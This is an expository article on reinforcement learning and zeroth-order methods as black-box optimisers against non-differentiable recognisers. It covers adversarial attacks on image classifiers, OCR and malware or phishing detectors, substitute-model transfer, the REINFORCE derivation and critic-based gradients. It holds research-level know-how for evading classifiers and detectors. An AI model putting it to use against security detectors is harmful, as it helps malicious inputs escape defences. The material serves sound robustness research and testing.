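# Reinforcement learning as a black-box optimiser against recognition systems that cannot be differentiated

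## What a recognition system reveals to someone who can only query it

A recognition system, or recogniser, is any program that maps an input to a label, a score or a transcription, such as an image classifier, a text reader or a malware detector. People outside the organisation that runs a recogniser can often only submit inputs and see what comes back. Reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program improves its choices by trial and error, can run a search using only these queries. The program changes the input, submits it, and uses the result to decide what to change next. Security researchers run such searches to find inputs that a recogniser gets wrong, and engineers use a similar method to train programs whose output a recogniser should read correctly.

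Both uses are possible without knowing how the recogniser works internally, but they depend on how much information it returns for each query, which varies greatly between systems.

### Levels of access

A colour photograph of a cat, 32 pixels wide and 32 high, consists of 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers, because each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. Researchers usually scale these numbers to lie between 0 and 1. A neural network that sorts such pictures into ten classes computes ten scores that add up to 1, which people treat as probabilities. The label is the class with the highest score.

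A query is one submission of the photograph together with the answer it returns. A person with black-box access can make queries but cannot see the system's code, its gradients or its weights (the numbers set by training). The answer may contain all ten scores, say 0.90 for "cat", 0.06 for "dog" and small amounts for the rest (score feedback), or only the word "cat" (label-only feedback). White-box access means full access to the weights, and so to the gradients. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), defines white-box attacks more broadly, to include knowledge of the training data, and uses "gray-box" for cases in between, such as when an attacker knows a network's design but not its weights. NIST considers black-box attacks the most practical kind because they use the same interface as ordinary users. White-box attacks serve mainly to test a system against the worst case.

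In practice, an attacker learns much more from ten scores than from one word. A slight change to the photograph may lower the score for "cat" from 0.90 to 0.89 without changing the label. An attacker can build on that change only if the system returns scores. Attacks that use only labels can need up to tens of thousands of closely similar queries, according to *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026).

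Text-recognition systems do not fit easily on this scale, because they return a string of characters. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep OCR Systems*, rank a string below a label as feedback because strings, unlike labels, do not come from a known, finite list, so no clear event counts as a misclassification. That ranking is debatable, since an attacker can tell a page with thirty wrong letters from a page with three, and the paper itself computes a similarity between 0 and 1 from the returned text, which serves as a score.

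### Adversarial examples and their limits

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually slightly, so that a recogniser gets it wrong. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label, while a targeted attack is harder because it has to produce a label the attacker chose in advance.

The perturbation budget sets how large an alteration can be and still count as slight. Researchers mostly measure the alteration in one of two ways. The maximum norm is the largest change to any of the picture's 3,072 numbers, regardless of how many of them change. The Euclidean norm is the ordinary distance between the original and altered pictures, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared changes. For pictures of this size, a common budget under the maximum norm is 8/255. Image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so this budget lets every value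 move up or down by at most eight steps, about 3% of the range.

Which of two changes is smaller can depend on the norm. If all 3,072 numbers move by the full eight steps, the maximum norm is 0.031 and the Euclidean norm is about 1.74. If only one number changes, from 0 to 1, both norms equal 1. The second change is smaller by the Euclidean norm, but its maximum norm is about 30 times the 8/255 budget. Carlini and Wagner (2016) used both norms in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* and cautioned that no such distance matches human perception perfectly. The norms are even less meaningful for programs and network traffic, which must still work after they are altered.

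Many papers also limit the number of queries. Under the formal definition in *Dashed Line Defense* (2026), the attacker starts from a correctly classified input and must change its label within a fixed perturbation budget and a fixed number of queries.

The attack success rate is the share of attempted inputs for which the recogniser errs within the limits, so it depends on which inputs are attempted. *Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision* (Krone, Hoemann and Hallerbach, 2026) tests its method on the 9,498 images that its small-picture classifier already labelled correctly, and counts an attack as failed if it has not succeeded after 10,000 queries. *Beyond the Efficiency-Efficacy Dilemma* (Alevcan, Ali and colleagues, 2026), a study of malware detection, defines the rate over all test examples. Its detector was right on 88.2% of unaltered files,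 so an attack that changed nothing would score about 12% under this definition. The paper's best result, 52.9%, therefore overstates what the alterations achieved.

### What a gradient is worth

A gradient is a list of slopes, one for each input number. Each slope is the rate at which some quantity, such as the score for "cat", changes as that number increases. With white-box access to a neural network, a single backward pass (a calculation also used in training) gives all 3,072 slopes at once. The simplest attack, the fast gradient sign method, uses only the sign of each slope. It shifts every number by the full budget in the direction that lowers the correct label's score, and this single step is often enough to make the network misclassify the input.

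A query with score feedback gives the score at one point but not the slope. To measure a slope, the attacker has to nudge one number in the image, query again and divide the change in score by the size of the nudge. Doing this for all 3,072 numbers in the photograph takes 3,072 queries plus one for the starting point, or 6,144 if the attacker nudges each number both up and down. The attacker has to repeat these measurements after every step, because the slopes change when the picture does. A colour scan of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels contains about 3.1 million numbers, so the two-sided method would need over six million queries per step.

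The attack is harder when the system returns only a label. Nearly every tiny change to the input leaves the label as "cat", so the attacker could make 3,073 queries and get the same answer each time.

Some methods avoid measuring slopes one by one by changing all the numbers at once in random directions and averaging the results into a rough slope. Others skip slopes and use random search, which *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) describes as trying a random change and keeping it only if the score of the correct class falls. Reinforcement learning can use the score-function estimator, which estimates a gradient for the agent from the rewards of sampled actions. Because of such shortcuts, recent black-box attacks typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, according to NIST.

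### Three meanings of "non-differentiable"

Papers on this subject regularly call their target non-differentiable, but depending on the paper, this can mean that the recogniser is a step function, that the pipeline contains a discrete step, or that the network is smooth but its owner keeps the gradient private.

Decision trees are the standard example of a step function. A tree compares one input number with a threshold, branches, compares another, and ends at a leaf that holds a fixed output. Random forests and boosted trees combine many such trees, often hundreds. The output is constant within each small region of inputs and jumps at the thresholds. *An Invitation to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Jaeger and Geiger, 2023) points out that step functions do have a derivative almost everywhere, but it is zero, so it gives an optimiser neither a direction nor a distance. Even with white-box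 access to every threshold in the forest, there would be no useful slope to compute.

Rajhans and Khawarev (2026), in *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, showed that relying on estimated slopes can badly mislead a tester. They attacked boosted trees that detect phishing addresses from 48 features, and averaged the detector's accuracy over perturbation budgets from zero to 0.3 standard deviations per feature. Average accuracy was 0.98 against an attack that estimates slopes by nudging features, practically the same as with no attack, but 0.36 against random search. The slope-based attack used 980 queries at each budget and random search used 150. In a separate test, extending the slope-based attack from 20 steps to 200 made no difference. The detector had looked robust only because the estimated slopes were almost all zero. These are single runs on 300 test examples, but the gap is far too large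 for that to explain it.

White-box access to trees does help in other ways. *An Efficient Adversarial Attack for Tree Ensembles* (Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh, 2020) replaces the missing gradient with a discrete search that moves between neighbouring combinations of leaves. *Scalable Whitebox Attacks on Tree-based Models* (Castiglione, Ding and colleagues, 2022) replaces each threshold with a smooth curve and then uses ordinary gradient descent.

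In the second situation, the model is a differentiable network, but something around it is not differentiable. The text reader that Sun and colleagues attacked has public weights, but its software rounds every pixel to one of 256 levels and compresses the page image as a JPEG before passing it to the network, then turns the network's output into text. Rounding can erase a small change to a pixel. The usual score for the text, edit distance, is not differentiable either, because it counts the whole-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one string into another. Sun and colleagues' pilot gives some idea of the difficulty, as the attack met its success threshold on none of nine test pages with at most 181 queries per page.

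In the third situation, the obstacle is limited access. The classifier for the cat photograph may be smooth from end to end, and its owner could compute all 3,072 slopes in one pass, but outsiders cannot because the interface returns only scores or labels. If it returns scores, an outsider can still use repeated queries to estimate the slopes. If it returns only labels, the outsider sees a step function, as in the first situation.

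### Where a substitute model helps

Attackers who cannot get a recogniser's gradients often train a substitute, a differentiable model that imitates the recogniser's outputs. They have white-box access to the substitute, so they craft adversarial examples on it and submit them to the real target, hoping they transfer.

Substitute models work best when the target has a gradient that the attacker cannot see, because they then have a smooth function to imitate. In *Transferability in Machine Learning*, Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016) trained substitutes on labels alone and used them to attack a digit classifier hosted by Amazon. After 800 queries, the classifier misclassified 96% of their adversarial examples. However, the alterations were as large as 0.3 of each pixel's range, nearly ten times the 8/255 budget, and Amazon's model was a simple logistic regression. The same rate is unlikely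 with so few queries against a modern network under a tight budget.

For step functions the evidence is mixed. In the same work, neural substitutes agreed with most kinds of target on 77% to 83% of test digits, but with a decision tree on only 48%. Yet the tree was the easiest model to fool with examples crafted on other models, and it misclassified 87% of those made for a logistic regression. So a substitute that copies its target poorly can still produce examples that fool it. Ten years later, Alevcan and colleagues found something similar with a random forest that detected malware. Their substitute was right on only 74% of files, but examples made with it still raised the forest's error rate to 52.9%. Examples made with a single gradient step transferred better than those made with ten smaller steps, which raised the error rate to 45.2% at best. Alevcan and colleagues attribute this to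 the longer optimisation fitting quirks of the substitute that the forest does not share. They altered 30 summary statistics of each file rather than the file itself, so the result does not show that working malware would evade the detector.

Given enough data, a substitute can also approximate a discrete step in the pipeline. In *Unknown-box Approximation to Improve Optical Character Recognition Performance* (2021), Randika, Ray and colleagues wanted to clean up images of shop receipts so that an existing text reader would make fewer mistakes. They trained a neural network to imitate the reader and passed its gradient back to the cleaning program. The share of words that the reader Tesseract got right rose from 54.5% to 83.4%. This beat a version that used the score-function estimator, although that version sampled only ten variations of each image to save time. Sun and colleagues doubt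 that the approach would work on their own target, a reader of whole document pages, because imitating it would take a large labelled collection and transfer to such a specialised model is unreliable. A substitute comes with no guarantee in any of the three situations, a weakness that *Contract And Conquer* (2026) finds in black-box attacks generally.

### A query session in the terms of reinforcement learning

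Reinforcement learning can learn directly from the real recogniser's answers, without a substitute for it. Its vocabulary comes from problems such as games and robot control. The agent is the program that makes the choices. The state is the information it has when it chooses, an action is what it does, and the reward is a number it receives afterwards and is trained to maximise. The policy is the probability distribution from which the agent draws its actions. An episode is one run from start to finish.

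Krone and colleagues treat the cat photograph as the state and a perturbation as the action. The perturbation is a list of 3,072 changes that a formula squeezes to stay within the budget. The agent adds it to the photograph and makes one query with score feedback. The reward is the logarithm of the highest score among the wrong classes minus the logarithm of the score for "cat". With the scores given earlier, 0.06 for "dog" and 0.90 for "cat", the reward is about −2.7. If a perturbation changes them to 0.30 and 0.60, the reward rises to −0.7. Once the reward passes zero, a wrong class scores higher than "cat" and the session ends in success.

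The policy in this design is a set of bell curves, one for each of the 3,072 numbers, each with a centre and a width that training adjusts. The agent samples widely at first, and as rewards come in, the curves shift towards perturbations that did well. Each episode lasts a single step, because the agent always returns to the original photograph and no action affects what it faces next. It is debatable whether this counts as reinforcement learning. Krone and colleagues call their method only "inspired" by it, while Jaeger and Geiger introduce the field through one-step problems of this kind, including the classification of 32 by 32 images.

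Learning is harder when the system returns only a label. If the reward is 1 for a wrong label and 0 otherwise, every perturbation receives 0 until the first success, so the agent has no basis for preferring one over another.

Other recognisers need longer episodes. In *Deep PackGen* (2023), the agent starts with a packet of malicious network traffic and applies a modification from a fixed list. It submits the altered packet to the classifier, then chooses the next modification based on that packet. The episode ends when the packet evades detection or the agent reaches a step limit. Because each action changes the state, the agent has to learn which sequences of modifications work well.

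## How an agent gets a gradient from a system it cannot differentiate

After each batch of queries, an agent that learns from a recogniser's answers must adjust its policy to earn more reward from the next batch. The recogniser's gradient would show which way to adjust it, but a decision tree has no useful gradient, and the agent cannot access a hosted network's gradients. Reinforcement learning instead differentiates the average reward with respect to the policy's parameters. The agent's designer chose the formula for the policy, so the policy's derivatives are always available.

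### From the best input to the best distribution

Let u be an input, or a change to one, and R(u) the reward computed from the recogniser's answer. The original problem is to find the u with the largest R(u). In the 2018 blog post *The Policy of Truth*, machine-learning researcher Benjamin Recht explains why an agent can look for a probability distribution over inputs instead. The average reward under a distribution cannot exceed the best single reward, and a distribution that puts all its probability on the best input reaches it, so both problems have the same best value.

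This holds only if the agent can choose any distribution. In practice the policy comes from a limited family, often bell curves (Gaussians), and a bell curve of fixed width cannot put all its probability on a single point. In Recht's example, the reward is minus the squared distance from a target. If an input has d numbers and the policy varies each with standard deviation σ, the best centre is still the target, but the average reward there is σ²d below the maximum.

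Suppose an agent can submit only picture A or picture B, and it picks A with probability p. Its average reward is p × R(A) + (1 − p) × R(B), and the slope of that average in p is R(A) − R(B). Two queries give the slope exactly, however the recogniser arrived at its answers.

### The derivation

Real inputs are far too numerous to query one by one, so the agent needs a version of this slope that it can estimate from samples. Mohamed, Rosca and colleagues (2019), in *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning*, derive it in a few lines. Write θ for the policy's parameters, p(u; θ) for the probability density that the policy gives to input u, and ∇ for the gradient with respect to θ. The average reward J weights each reward by its probability:

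J(θ) = ∫ R(u) p(u; θ) du

Now differentiate, and move the derivative inside the integral. The parameters θ appear only in p, so R(u) is just a fixed multiplier:

∇J(θ) = ∫ R(u) ∇p(u; θ) du

The derivative has fallen on the policy, and the recogniser's own slope appears nowhere. Samples cannot estimate this expression yet, because it is not an average over inputs drawn from the policy. The rule for differentiating a logarithm, ∇log p = ∇p / p, fixes that. It allows p ∇log p to replace ∇p:

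∇J(θ) = ∫ p(u; θ) R(u) ∇log p(u; θ) du

The right-hand side is the average of R(u) ∇log p(u; θ) over inputs drawn from the policy. The agent draws N inputs, queries the recogniser with each, and computes:

estimate = (1/N) × the sum of R(u) ∇log p(u; θ) over the N inputs

The score-function estimator, which Ronald Williams published in 1992 under the name REINFORCE, multiplies ∇log p(u; θ) by the reward. The gradient gives the direction in which to move the parameters θ to make the input u more likely, and the reward sets how far to move. As Jaeger and Geiger explain, the probabilities have to add up to 1, so making one input more likely makes others less likely. Inputs with high rewards therefore become more likely relative to the others, even when every reward is positive.

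The derivation also works with a sum in place of the integral. The estimator therefore applies to both discrete and continuous choices, as *Extending Pathwise Gradients to Discrete Random Variables via Finite-Order Relaxation* (2026) notes.

The estimator's conditions apply mainly to the policy. Mohamed and colleagues require the policy's probabilities p to change smoothly with θ, and the product of reward and probability to be well enough behaved for the derivative to move inside the integral. The reward can be discontinuous. However, the method fails if the parameters set the edge of the range from which the policy draws. In their example, the policy draws u evenly between 0 and θ and earns a reward equal to u. The average reward is θ/2, so the true slope is 1/2, but the estimator gives −1/2 on average, which would move the agent in the wrong direction.

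Agents usually subtract a baseline b from each reward before multiplying it by ∇log p. This does not change the gradient estimate on average, but a well-chosen baseline reduces its noise. The average stays the same because the total probability is always 1, so its gradient is zero. ∇log p therefore averages to zero over the policy's draws, and so does any constant multiple of it.

### A reward with no slope

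Suppose the input is a single number u, and the reward R is 1 if u exceeds 1 and 0 otherwise, as it could be for a recogniser that returns only a label and switches labels at u = 1. The slope of R is zero on both sides of this threshold and undefined at it.

The average reward can have a usable slope even when the reward itself has none. Suppose the reward is 1 when an action exceeds 1 and 0 otherwise, and the policy draws actions from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The average reward is then the probability that a draw exceeds 1, which is 0.159. Raising the mean slightly increases this probability at a rate of 0.242 per unit, which is the height of the bell curve at 1.

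The estimator finds this slope from samples by multiplying each draw's reward by the derivative of log p with respect to μ, then averaging the results. For a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, that derivative is (u − μ)/σ², which here equals u. A draw of −0.4 has a reward of 0 and contributes 0, while a draw of 1.5 has a reward of 1 and contributes 1.5. About 16% of draws contribute, always with a positive number, and the average over all draws approaches 0.242 as their number grows.

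Averaging the slopes of R itself over the same draws would give exactly zero. *Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?* (Suh, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2022) uses the same kind of step function to show that this average can mislead. Every sampled slope is zero, so the samples do not vary and the average looks certain even though it is wrong. The slope-based attack on boosted trees that Rajhans and Khawarev tested failed for a similar reason.

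The estimator is noisy. In this example, a single-draw estimate has a standard deviation of 0.58, more than twice the gradient itself. Reducing the standard error to a tenth of the gradient takes about 580 queries, even for a policy with one adjustable number. Subtracting a baseline equal to the average reward, 0.159, cuts the variance by 30%, and the best constant baseline, about 0.40, cuts it by 47%. Baselines matter far more when all rewards share a large offset. Adding 10 to every reward leaves the ranking of inputs unchanged, but raises the standard deviation to 10.4 if there is no baseline.

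### Exploration as smoothing

The average reward, plotted against the policy's mean, is an S-shaped curve that rises gradually from 0 to 1. The agent climbs this smoothed curve instead of the original step. The smoothing comes entirely from the random draws the agent uses to explore. If the agent explores less, the curve gets closer to the step and its slope far from the threshold disappears. The following values are for a policy with its mean at 0.

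| Standard deviation | Average reward | Gradient with respect to the mean |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | about 10⁻²³ | about 10⁻²¹ |
| 0.5 | 0.023 | 0.108 |
| 1 | 0.159 | 0.242 |
| 2 | 0.309 | 0.176 |
| 10 | 0.460 | 0.040 |

With a standard deviation of 0.1, the threshold is ten standard deviations away. The formula is still correct, but the agent would need around 10²³ queries to see one reward, so in practice every gradient estimate will be zero. With a standard deviation of 10, nearly half of all draws succeed, and moving the mean barely changes the success rate. The gradient is largest when the standard deviation equals the distance from the mean to the threshold, but the agent does not know that distance in advance.

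Randika and colleagues ran into both problems when they used the estimator to train their program for cleaning up receipt images. The text reader's output hardly changed if they added too little noise to an image, and the reader returned empty text every time if they added too much. The gradient was zero in both cases. They chose a standard deviation of 0.05 for the noise by trial and error, with pixels scaled from 0 to 1.

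A policy can also learn its own spread. In the threshold example, a larger standard deviation raises the average reward while the mean is below 1, so the agent widens its search until the mean passes 1 and then narrows it. The tutorial *Getting the hang of policy gradients by reframing optimization as RL* shows a similar run of 50,000 episodes. The reward is 1 only within 0.5 of the target, 5, and the policy starts as a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 4, so fewer than 1% of its first draws receive a reward. The mean moves slowly for a long time while the spread grows, but once the policy has found the rewarding region, the mean converges on the target and the spread shrinks.

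Wang, Herbert and Gao (2024) show in *Mollification Effects of Policy Gradient Methods* that more randomness also smooths the objective, which makes it easier to climb but takes it further from the original. If the policy in the tutorial had kept its initial spread, it would have earned a reward on only 20% of draws even with its mean exactly on target. A wide policy can also earn more on average over a broad region of moderate reward than at a narrow peak. Narrowing the policy removes this distortion, but according to the tutorial, the variance of the gradient estimate can then grow in proportion to 1/σ². Wang and colleagues explain the difficulty by showing that policy gradient methods are equivalent to solving the heat equation backwards in time, a problem known for magnifying small errors.

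### The equivalence with zeroth-order optimisation

Zeroth-order optimisation, which uses only function values, arrives at the same formula without mentioning policies or agents. A common version starts at the current point x and draws a random direction w, with each coordinate taken from a standard bell curve. It takes a step of size σ in that direction and computes:

w × [R(x + σw) − R(x)] / σ

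The gradient estimate for each direction is the change in reward per unit of step, multiplied by the direction. The method averages these estimates over several directions and moves x in the direction of the average.

Qiu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Zeroth-Order Optimization is Secretly Single-Step Policy Optimization*, prove two equivalences, the first of which is between objectives. Zeroth-order methods of this kind implicitly maximise a smoothed function, the average of R(x + σw) over random directions w. This average is also the expected reward of a policy that draws u = x + σw and stops after one step.

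The other concerns the estimate. For a Gaussian policy centred on x, the derivative of log p with respect to the centre is (u − x)/σ², which equals w/σ when u = x + σw. REINFORCE with baseline b therefore computes w × [R(x + σw) − b] / σ. Setting b to R(x), the reward at the current point, gives exactly the zeroth-order formula, so the R(x) subtracted in that formula's finite difference is a baseline.

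The reward at the current point is not always a good baseline. In the threshold example it is 0, so subtracting it changes nothing, while subtracting the average reward would have cut the variance by 30%. Qiu and colleagues therefore use an average of recent rewards instead, and their test attacks then needed fewer iterations.

They extend the result more loosely to directions drawn evenly from a sphere or from the coordinate axes, where the two estimates agree up to a scaling factor. Each choice of directions still has its own smoothed objective. For directions on a sphere with 3,072 coordinates, the scaling factor is too small for ordinary computer arithmetic to represent.

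Qiu and colleagues overstate the novelty of the connection when they call it "previously unrecognized". Suh and colleagues had already used the same estimator with the same baseline in 2022, and gave REINFORCE as another name for it. *The Policy of Truth* presented REINFORCE as a general method that needs only function values. *An Introduction to Zero-Order Optimization Techniques for Robotics* (2025) also describes a random policy as smoothing over actions. Qiu and colleagues add a precise statement of the connection and a proof.

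The equivalence suggests that reinforcement learning is not a distinct kind of optimiser, at least when it attacks a single photograph using a bell-curve policy of fixed width and one query per episode. In that case, two research groups could do the same calculations and publish them under different names. If one reports better results, the cause must be something like the baseline, the step size or the tuning. Recht goes further and dismisses policy gradient methods in general as random search.

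The theorems cover only one-step policies that draw around a single point. Krone and colleagues' algorithm, RIBA, departs from this slightly by adjusting the widths of its bell curves. A policy that is a neural network with the photograph as its input differs more, because what it learns from one photograph can carry over to others. The theorems also don't cover agents that edit a network packet over several steps, because each edit affects what the agent can do next. Reinforcement learning is best understood as a broader framework that contains this kind of zeroth-order optimisation as its simplest case.

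### Learning a critic and following its slope

An agent can also train a neural network, the critic, to predict the reward. It stores each input with the reward it earned, and trains the critic to predict the reward from the input by reducing the squared error. If there are only a few possible actions, the agent can take the one with the highest predicted reward. Jaeger and Geiger trained an image classifier this way, treating its ten labels as actions, and it reached 95.4% accuracy, compared with 95.1% with the usual training method.

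A perturbation of 3,072 continuous values has too many possible settings for the agent to compare, so it uses a policy network to propose one. It trains this policy to raise the critic's prediction. By the chain rule, the gradient is the slope of the prediction with respect to the action, multiplied by the slope of the action with respect to the policy's parameters. The agent has access to both networks, so it can compute both slopes exactly. This is called a deterministic policy gradient because the policy proposes a single action, whereas REINFORCE needs a distribution over actions. The recogniser supplies the critic's training data and does not need to be differentiable.

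A critic is much like the substitute models that attackers train, but it predicts the reward and usually keeps learning as the policy changes. Randika and colleagues compare their system to deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), a well-known algorithm that trains a critic. Their system alternates between two updates. It first adds noise to a cleaned image, sends the noisy image to both the text reader and the imitating network, and adjusts the network to match the reader more closely. It then holds the network fixed and uses its gradient to improve the cleaning program. *Learning Instance-Specific Parameters of Black-Box Models Using Differentiable Surrogates* (2024) alternates in the same way with a different imitating network.

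Their full comparison with the score-function estimator covers two text readers and two kinds of image. The figures are the percentage of words each reader recognised correctly.

| Reader and images | No cleaning | Score-function estimator | Imitating network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesseract, receipts | 54.5 | 69.2 | 83.4 |
| Tesseract, single words | 18.5 | 27.8 | 64.9 |
| EasyOCR, receipts | 29.7 | 46.6 | 68.0 |
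| EasyOCR, single words | 44.8 | 47.0 | 57.5 |

The imitating network did better in all four cases and trained faster, averaging 19 hours against 79 for the score-function version. The text reader was the bottleneck, and the score-function version called it ten times per image in each pass, compared with twice for the imitating network.

A critic can predict rewards accurately and still give the policy a poor gradient, because training fits the predicted rewards but the policy uses only their slopes. A ripple 0.01 high that repeats every 0.01 units changes a prediction by at most 0.01, yet it can change the slope by up to 6.3 in either direction. Na and Lee (2026), in *Soft Deterministic Policy Gradient with Gaussian Smoothing*, demonstrate the problem on a task where the action is a single number between −1 and 1 and the reward is 1 only in a narrow interval around 0.5. The critic they trained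 with DDPG varied irregularly across the range, and its slopes were noisy and unstable.

Even a perfect critic would be useless for a reward with a threshold, because it would reproduce the step and have a slope of zero. Na and Lee show that the ordinary policy gradient becomes the deterministic policy gradient as the policy's noise shrinks to zero. In the threshold example, the ordinary gradient has already fallen to about 10⁻²¹ at a standard deviation of 0.1. A critic can help with such a reward only because a neural network tends to round off the step, and it may not do so in a helpful way.

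Na and Lee address this by deliberately smoothing the critic. Their agent tries random variations around the policy's action and uses the critic's predicted values for them instead of its slopes. This amounts to applying the score-function estimator to the critic, where extra samples require no queries. On seven simulated control tasks with rewards rounded into steps, the method beat DDPG on six, although some gains were within the spread between runs. With the original, smoother rewards, DDPG did better on five of the seven.

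### Noise against systematic error

The score-function estimator is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions approaches the true gradient of the smoothed objective. A critic's gradient can be wrong in the same direction every time, and more samples from the same critic will not correct it. A policy trained to maximise the critic's predicted reward will tend to move towards inputs whose reward the critic overestimates. Querying the recognition system on those inputs can correct the critic, provided the agent keeps doing so.

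A critic lets the agent reuse past queries. The basic score-function formula needs inputs drawn from the current policy, so the agent discards its old ones after each update. A critic can keep learning from them, because an input's reward does not depend on which policy submitted it. Jaeger and Geiger describe the usual arrangement, a replay buffer that holds a fixed number of past results and drops the oldest first. If the recogniser's owner updates it, the stored rewards will be out of date.

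Score-function methods can also reuse queries, but this makes their gradient estimates biased. Qiu and colleagues reuse queries from several recent steps and prove that the resulting estimate averages the gradients at the current point and those past points. The error is small if the agent moves slowly.

Researchers disagree about how much bias matters in practice. Suh and colleagues warn that slopes can mislead even when a function is continuous, if it changes steeply enough. Suppose a sampled slope is 0 in 99% of cases and 100 in the remaining 1%. The average is 1, but about 90% of batches of ten samples will contain only zeros and so show no variation. Onoda, Parmas and colleagues (2026), in *Does "Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?" Give Better Policy Gradients?*, find that this effect played little part in standard robot-control tasks. They combined both kinds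 of estimate, giving more weight to whichever was less noisy at each step, and got strong results without checking for jumps. Their slopes came from a simulator's equations, whereas a critic's slopes also contain error from learning, so the finding is only indirect evidence for using critics.

An agent can also combine the two approaches by using a learned prediction of its average reward as the baseline in the score-function estimator. The gradient estimate does not use the prediction's slope, so a poor prediction makes the estimate noisier but does not bias it.

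## When an objective can be optimised this way and when it cannot

The score-function estimator needs only one number per input, so it seems to work on any objective that someone can measure. In *The Policy of Truth*, Recht accepts that policy gradient methods run on "essentially any problem", but doubts that they run well. Jaeger and Geiger are more optimistic, and point out that the agent can sample a reward whose formula nobody knows. For example, engineers can measure a program's running time but not calculate it. In *AutoAttacker*, Tsingenopoulos, Preuveneers and Joosen describe an agent that attacks an image classifier and, they claim, assumes nothing about the classifier's structure or differentiability.

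The claim that an agent can optimise any objective it can measure rests on four premises:

1. The agent can compute the reward from the recogniser's answers.
2. The policy sometimes samples inputs whose rewards differ.
3. The recogniser stays the same for long enough.
4. The agent can make enough queries.

If all four premises hold, the agent can raise its average reward, though it may get stuck before reaching the best possible value. None of the premises requires a gradient of the recogniser. Some recognisers don't satisfy them, and among those that do, the difficulty varies widely because "sometimes" and "enough" are imprecise.

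### What a reward can contain

Some objectives are not defined for a single input. Mean average precision, a standard measure for object detectors, depends on how the detector ranks its detections across a whole test set. An agent could treat the whole set as one input, but each reward would then require a query for every picture in the set. Jaeger and Geiger recommend replacing such a measure with a per-picture reward that correlates strongly with it.

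A recogniser's output can also omit the score used to calculate the reward. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues describe services that return only some of the possible classes. If an attacker wants the label "dog" and the service does not return it, the agent has no score for "dog" to increase.

With full score feedback, the reward can be defined in several ways. For a targeted attack, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues consider the target label's score, the change in that score since the previous step, and its lead over the best other label. Their formula sets the lead to zero until the target label comes first, so the lead alone would give an agent nothing to learn from early in the search. For a text reader, the reward can be based on the edit distance between its output and the correct text, if the designer knows the correct text. An attacker rewards a large distance, while someone training a program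 to produce readable images rewards a small one.

The agent can calculate other parts of the reward without the recogniser, such as the size of the alteration or the penalty for queries so far. If fooling the recogniser adds 1 to the reward and each query subtracts 0.01, another query is worth making only if its chance of success is above 1%, ignoring what the agent might learn from it. A reward that the agent can compute may still be a poor measure of what its designer wants.

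### Hard limits and penalties

A designer can impose a perturbation budget by building it into the environment, so that no action can exceed it, or by subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever the agent exceeds it.

Krone and colleagues build the limit on pixel changes into the environment. Their agent can output any number for each pixel value. The environment passes that number through tanh, an S-shaped function whose output lies between −1 and 1, and multiplies the result by the budget of 8/255. It then adds this to the photograph and clips the pixel values to the range 0 to 1. For example, if the agent outputs 3 for a pixel value of 0.98, tanh gives 0.995, and the pixel value rises by 0.031 to 1.011, which the environment clips to 1.

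Every query therefore tests a permitted input. But very different proposals can have almost the same effect. Raising a proposal from 3 to 4 changes tanh by less than 0.005, so once a policy has drifted to extreme values, there is little information about how to improve it.

If the budget is enforced by a penalty, the agent can still exceed it when the expected gain is larger than the penalty. Suppose success earns 1, and the agent loses ten times the amount by which it exceeds the budget. Exceeding it by 0.05 subtracts 0.5, so the agent benefits only if this raises its chance of success by more than 50 percentage points. If the penalty is 1,000 times the excess, the same breach subtracts 50, and the agent may learn little except to leave the input alone. The designer usually has to find a suitable weight for the penalty by experiment. Carlini and Wagner's white-box attack involves a similar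 choice, because it minimises the size of the alteration plus a weighted term for how far the network is from the desired mistake.

Hard limits suit rules that a program can check before it submits a query, such as the range of a pixel value or a cap on the number of queries. Penalties suit quantities with no natural cut-off, such as the size of an alteration that should be as small as possible. Some rules are hard to express either way. For example, no simple formula can guarantee that altered malware still runs, so a designer may let the agent make only edits that should leave it working.

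### A recogniser that accepts one string

Suppose a recogniser accepts exactly one of the 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible strings of 20 bits (zeros and ones), and the reward is 1 if it accepts a string and 0 if it rejects it. Each rejection rules out one string and gives no information about the others. Guessing without repetition takes (1,048,576 + 1)/2, or about 524,000, queries on average. *Complexity Theory for Discrete Black-Box Optimization Heuristics* (Doerr, 2018) gives the theorem that no black-box method, including any that learns, can do better.

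Now suppose the recogniser returns the number of correct bits. A searcher can start with any string and flip one bit at a time, keeping the flip if the count rises and undoing it if the count falls. This takes at most 21 queries, one for the starting string and one for each of the 20 bits.

The recogniser that returns a count gives far more information per query than the one that answers yes or no. For a random first guess, the count provides about 3.2 bits on average, while the yes-or-no answer provides about 0.00002 bits because it is almost certain to be "no".

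The score-function estimator applies equally to both problems. If a policy starts by choosing each bit at random with equal probability, a batch of 1,000 queries has about a 0.1% chance of including the accepted string. With yes-or-no answers, every reward is 0 until that happens, so the policy does not change. Because it can repeat failed guesses, it needs about 1,048,576 queries on average to find the string, twice as many as guessing without repetition.

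With counts, the agent can learn from every batch. Its estimates are noisy because the count also depends on the other 19 bits. Even with the average count as a baseline, it takes 76 queries to reduce the standard error of each bit's estimated slope to half the slope. The agent will need more than 21 queries, but its policy will improve steadily.

The yes-or-no recogniser technically satisfies the premise that the policy sometimes samples inputs with different rewards. The agent fails because it runs out of queries before it finds the accepted string. With a limit of 10,000 queries, even a searcher that never repeats a guess finds that string less than 1% of the time.

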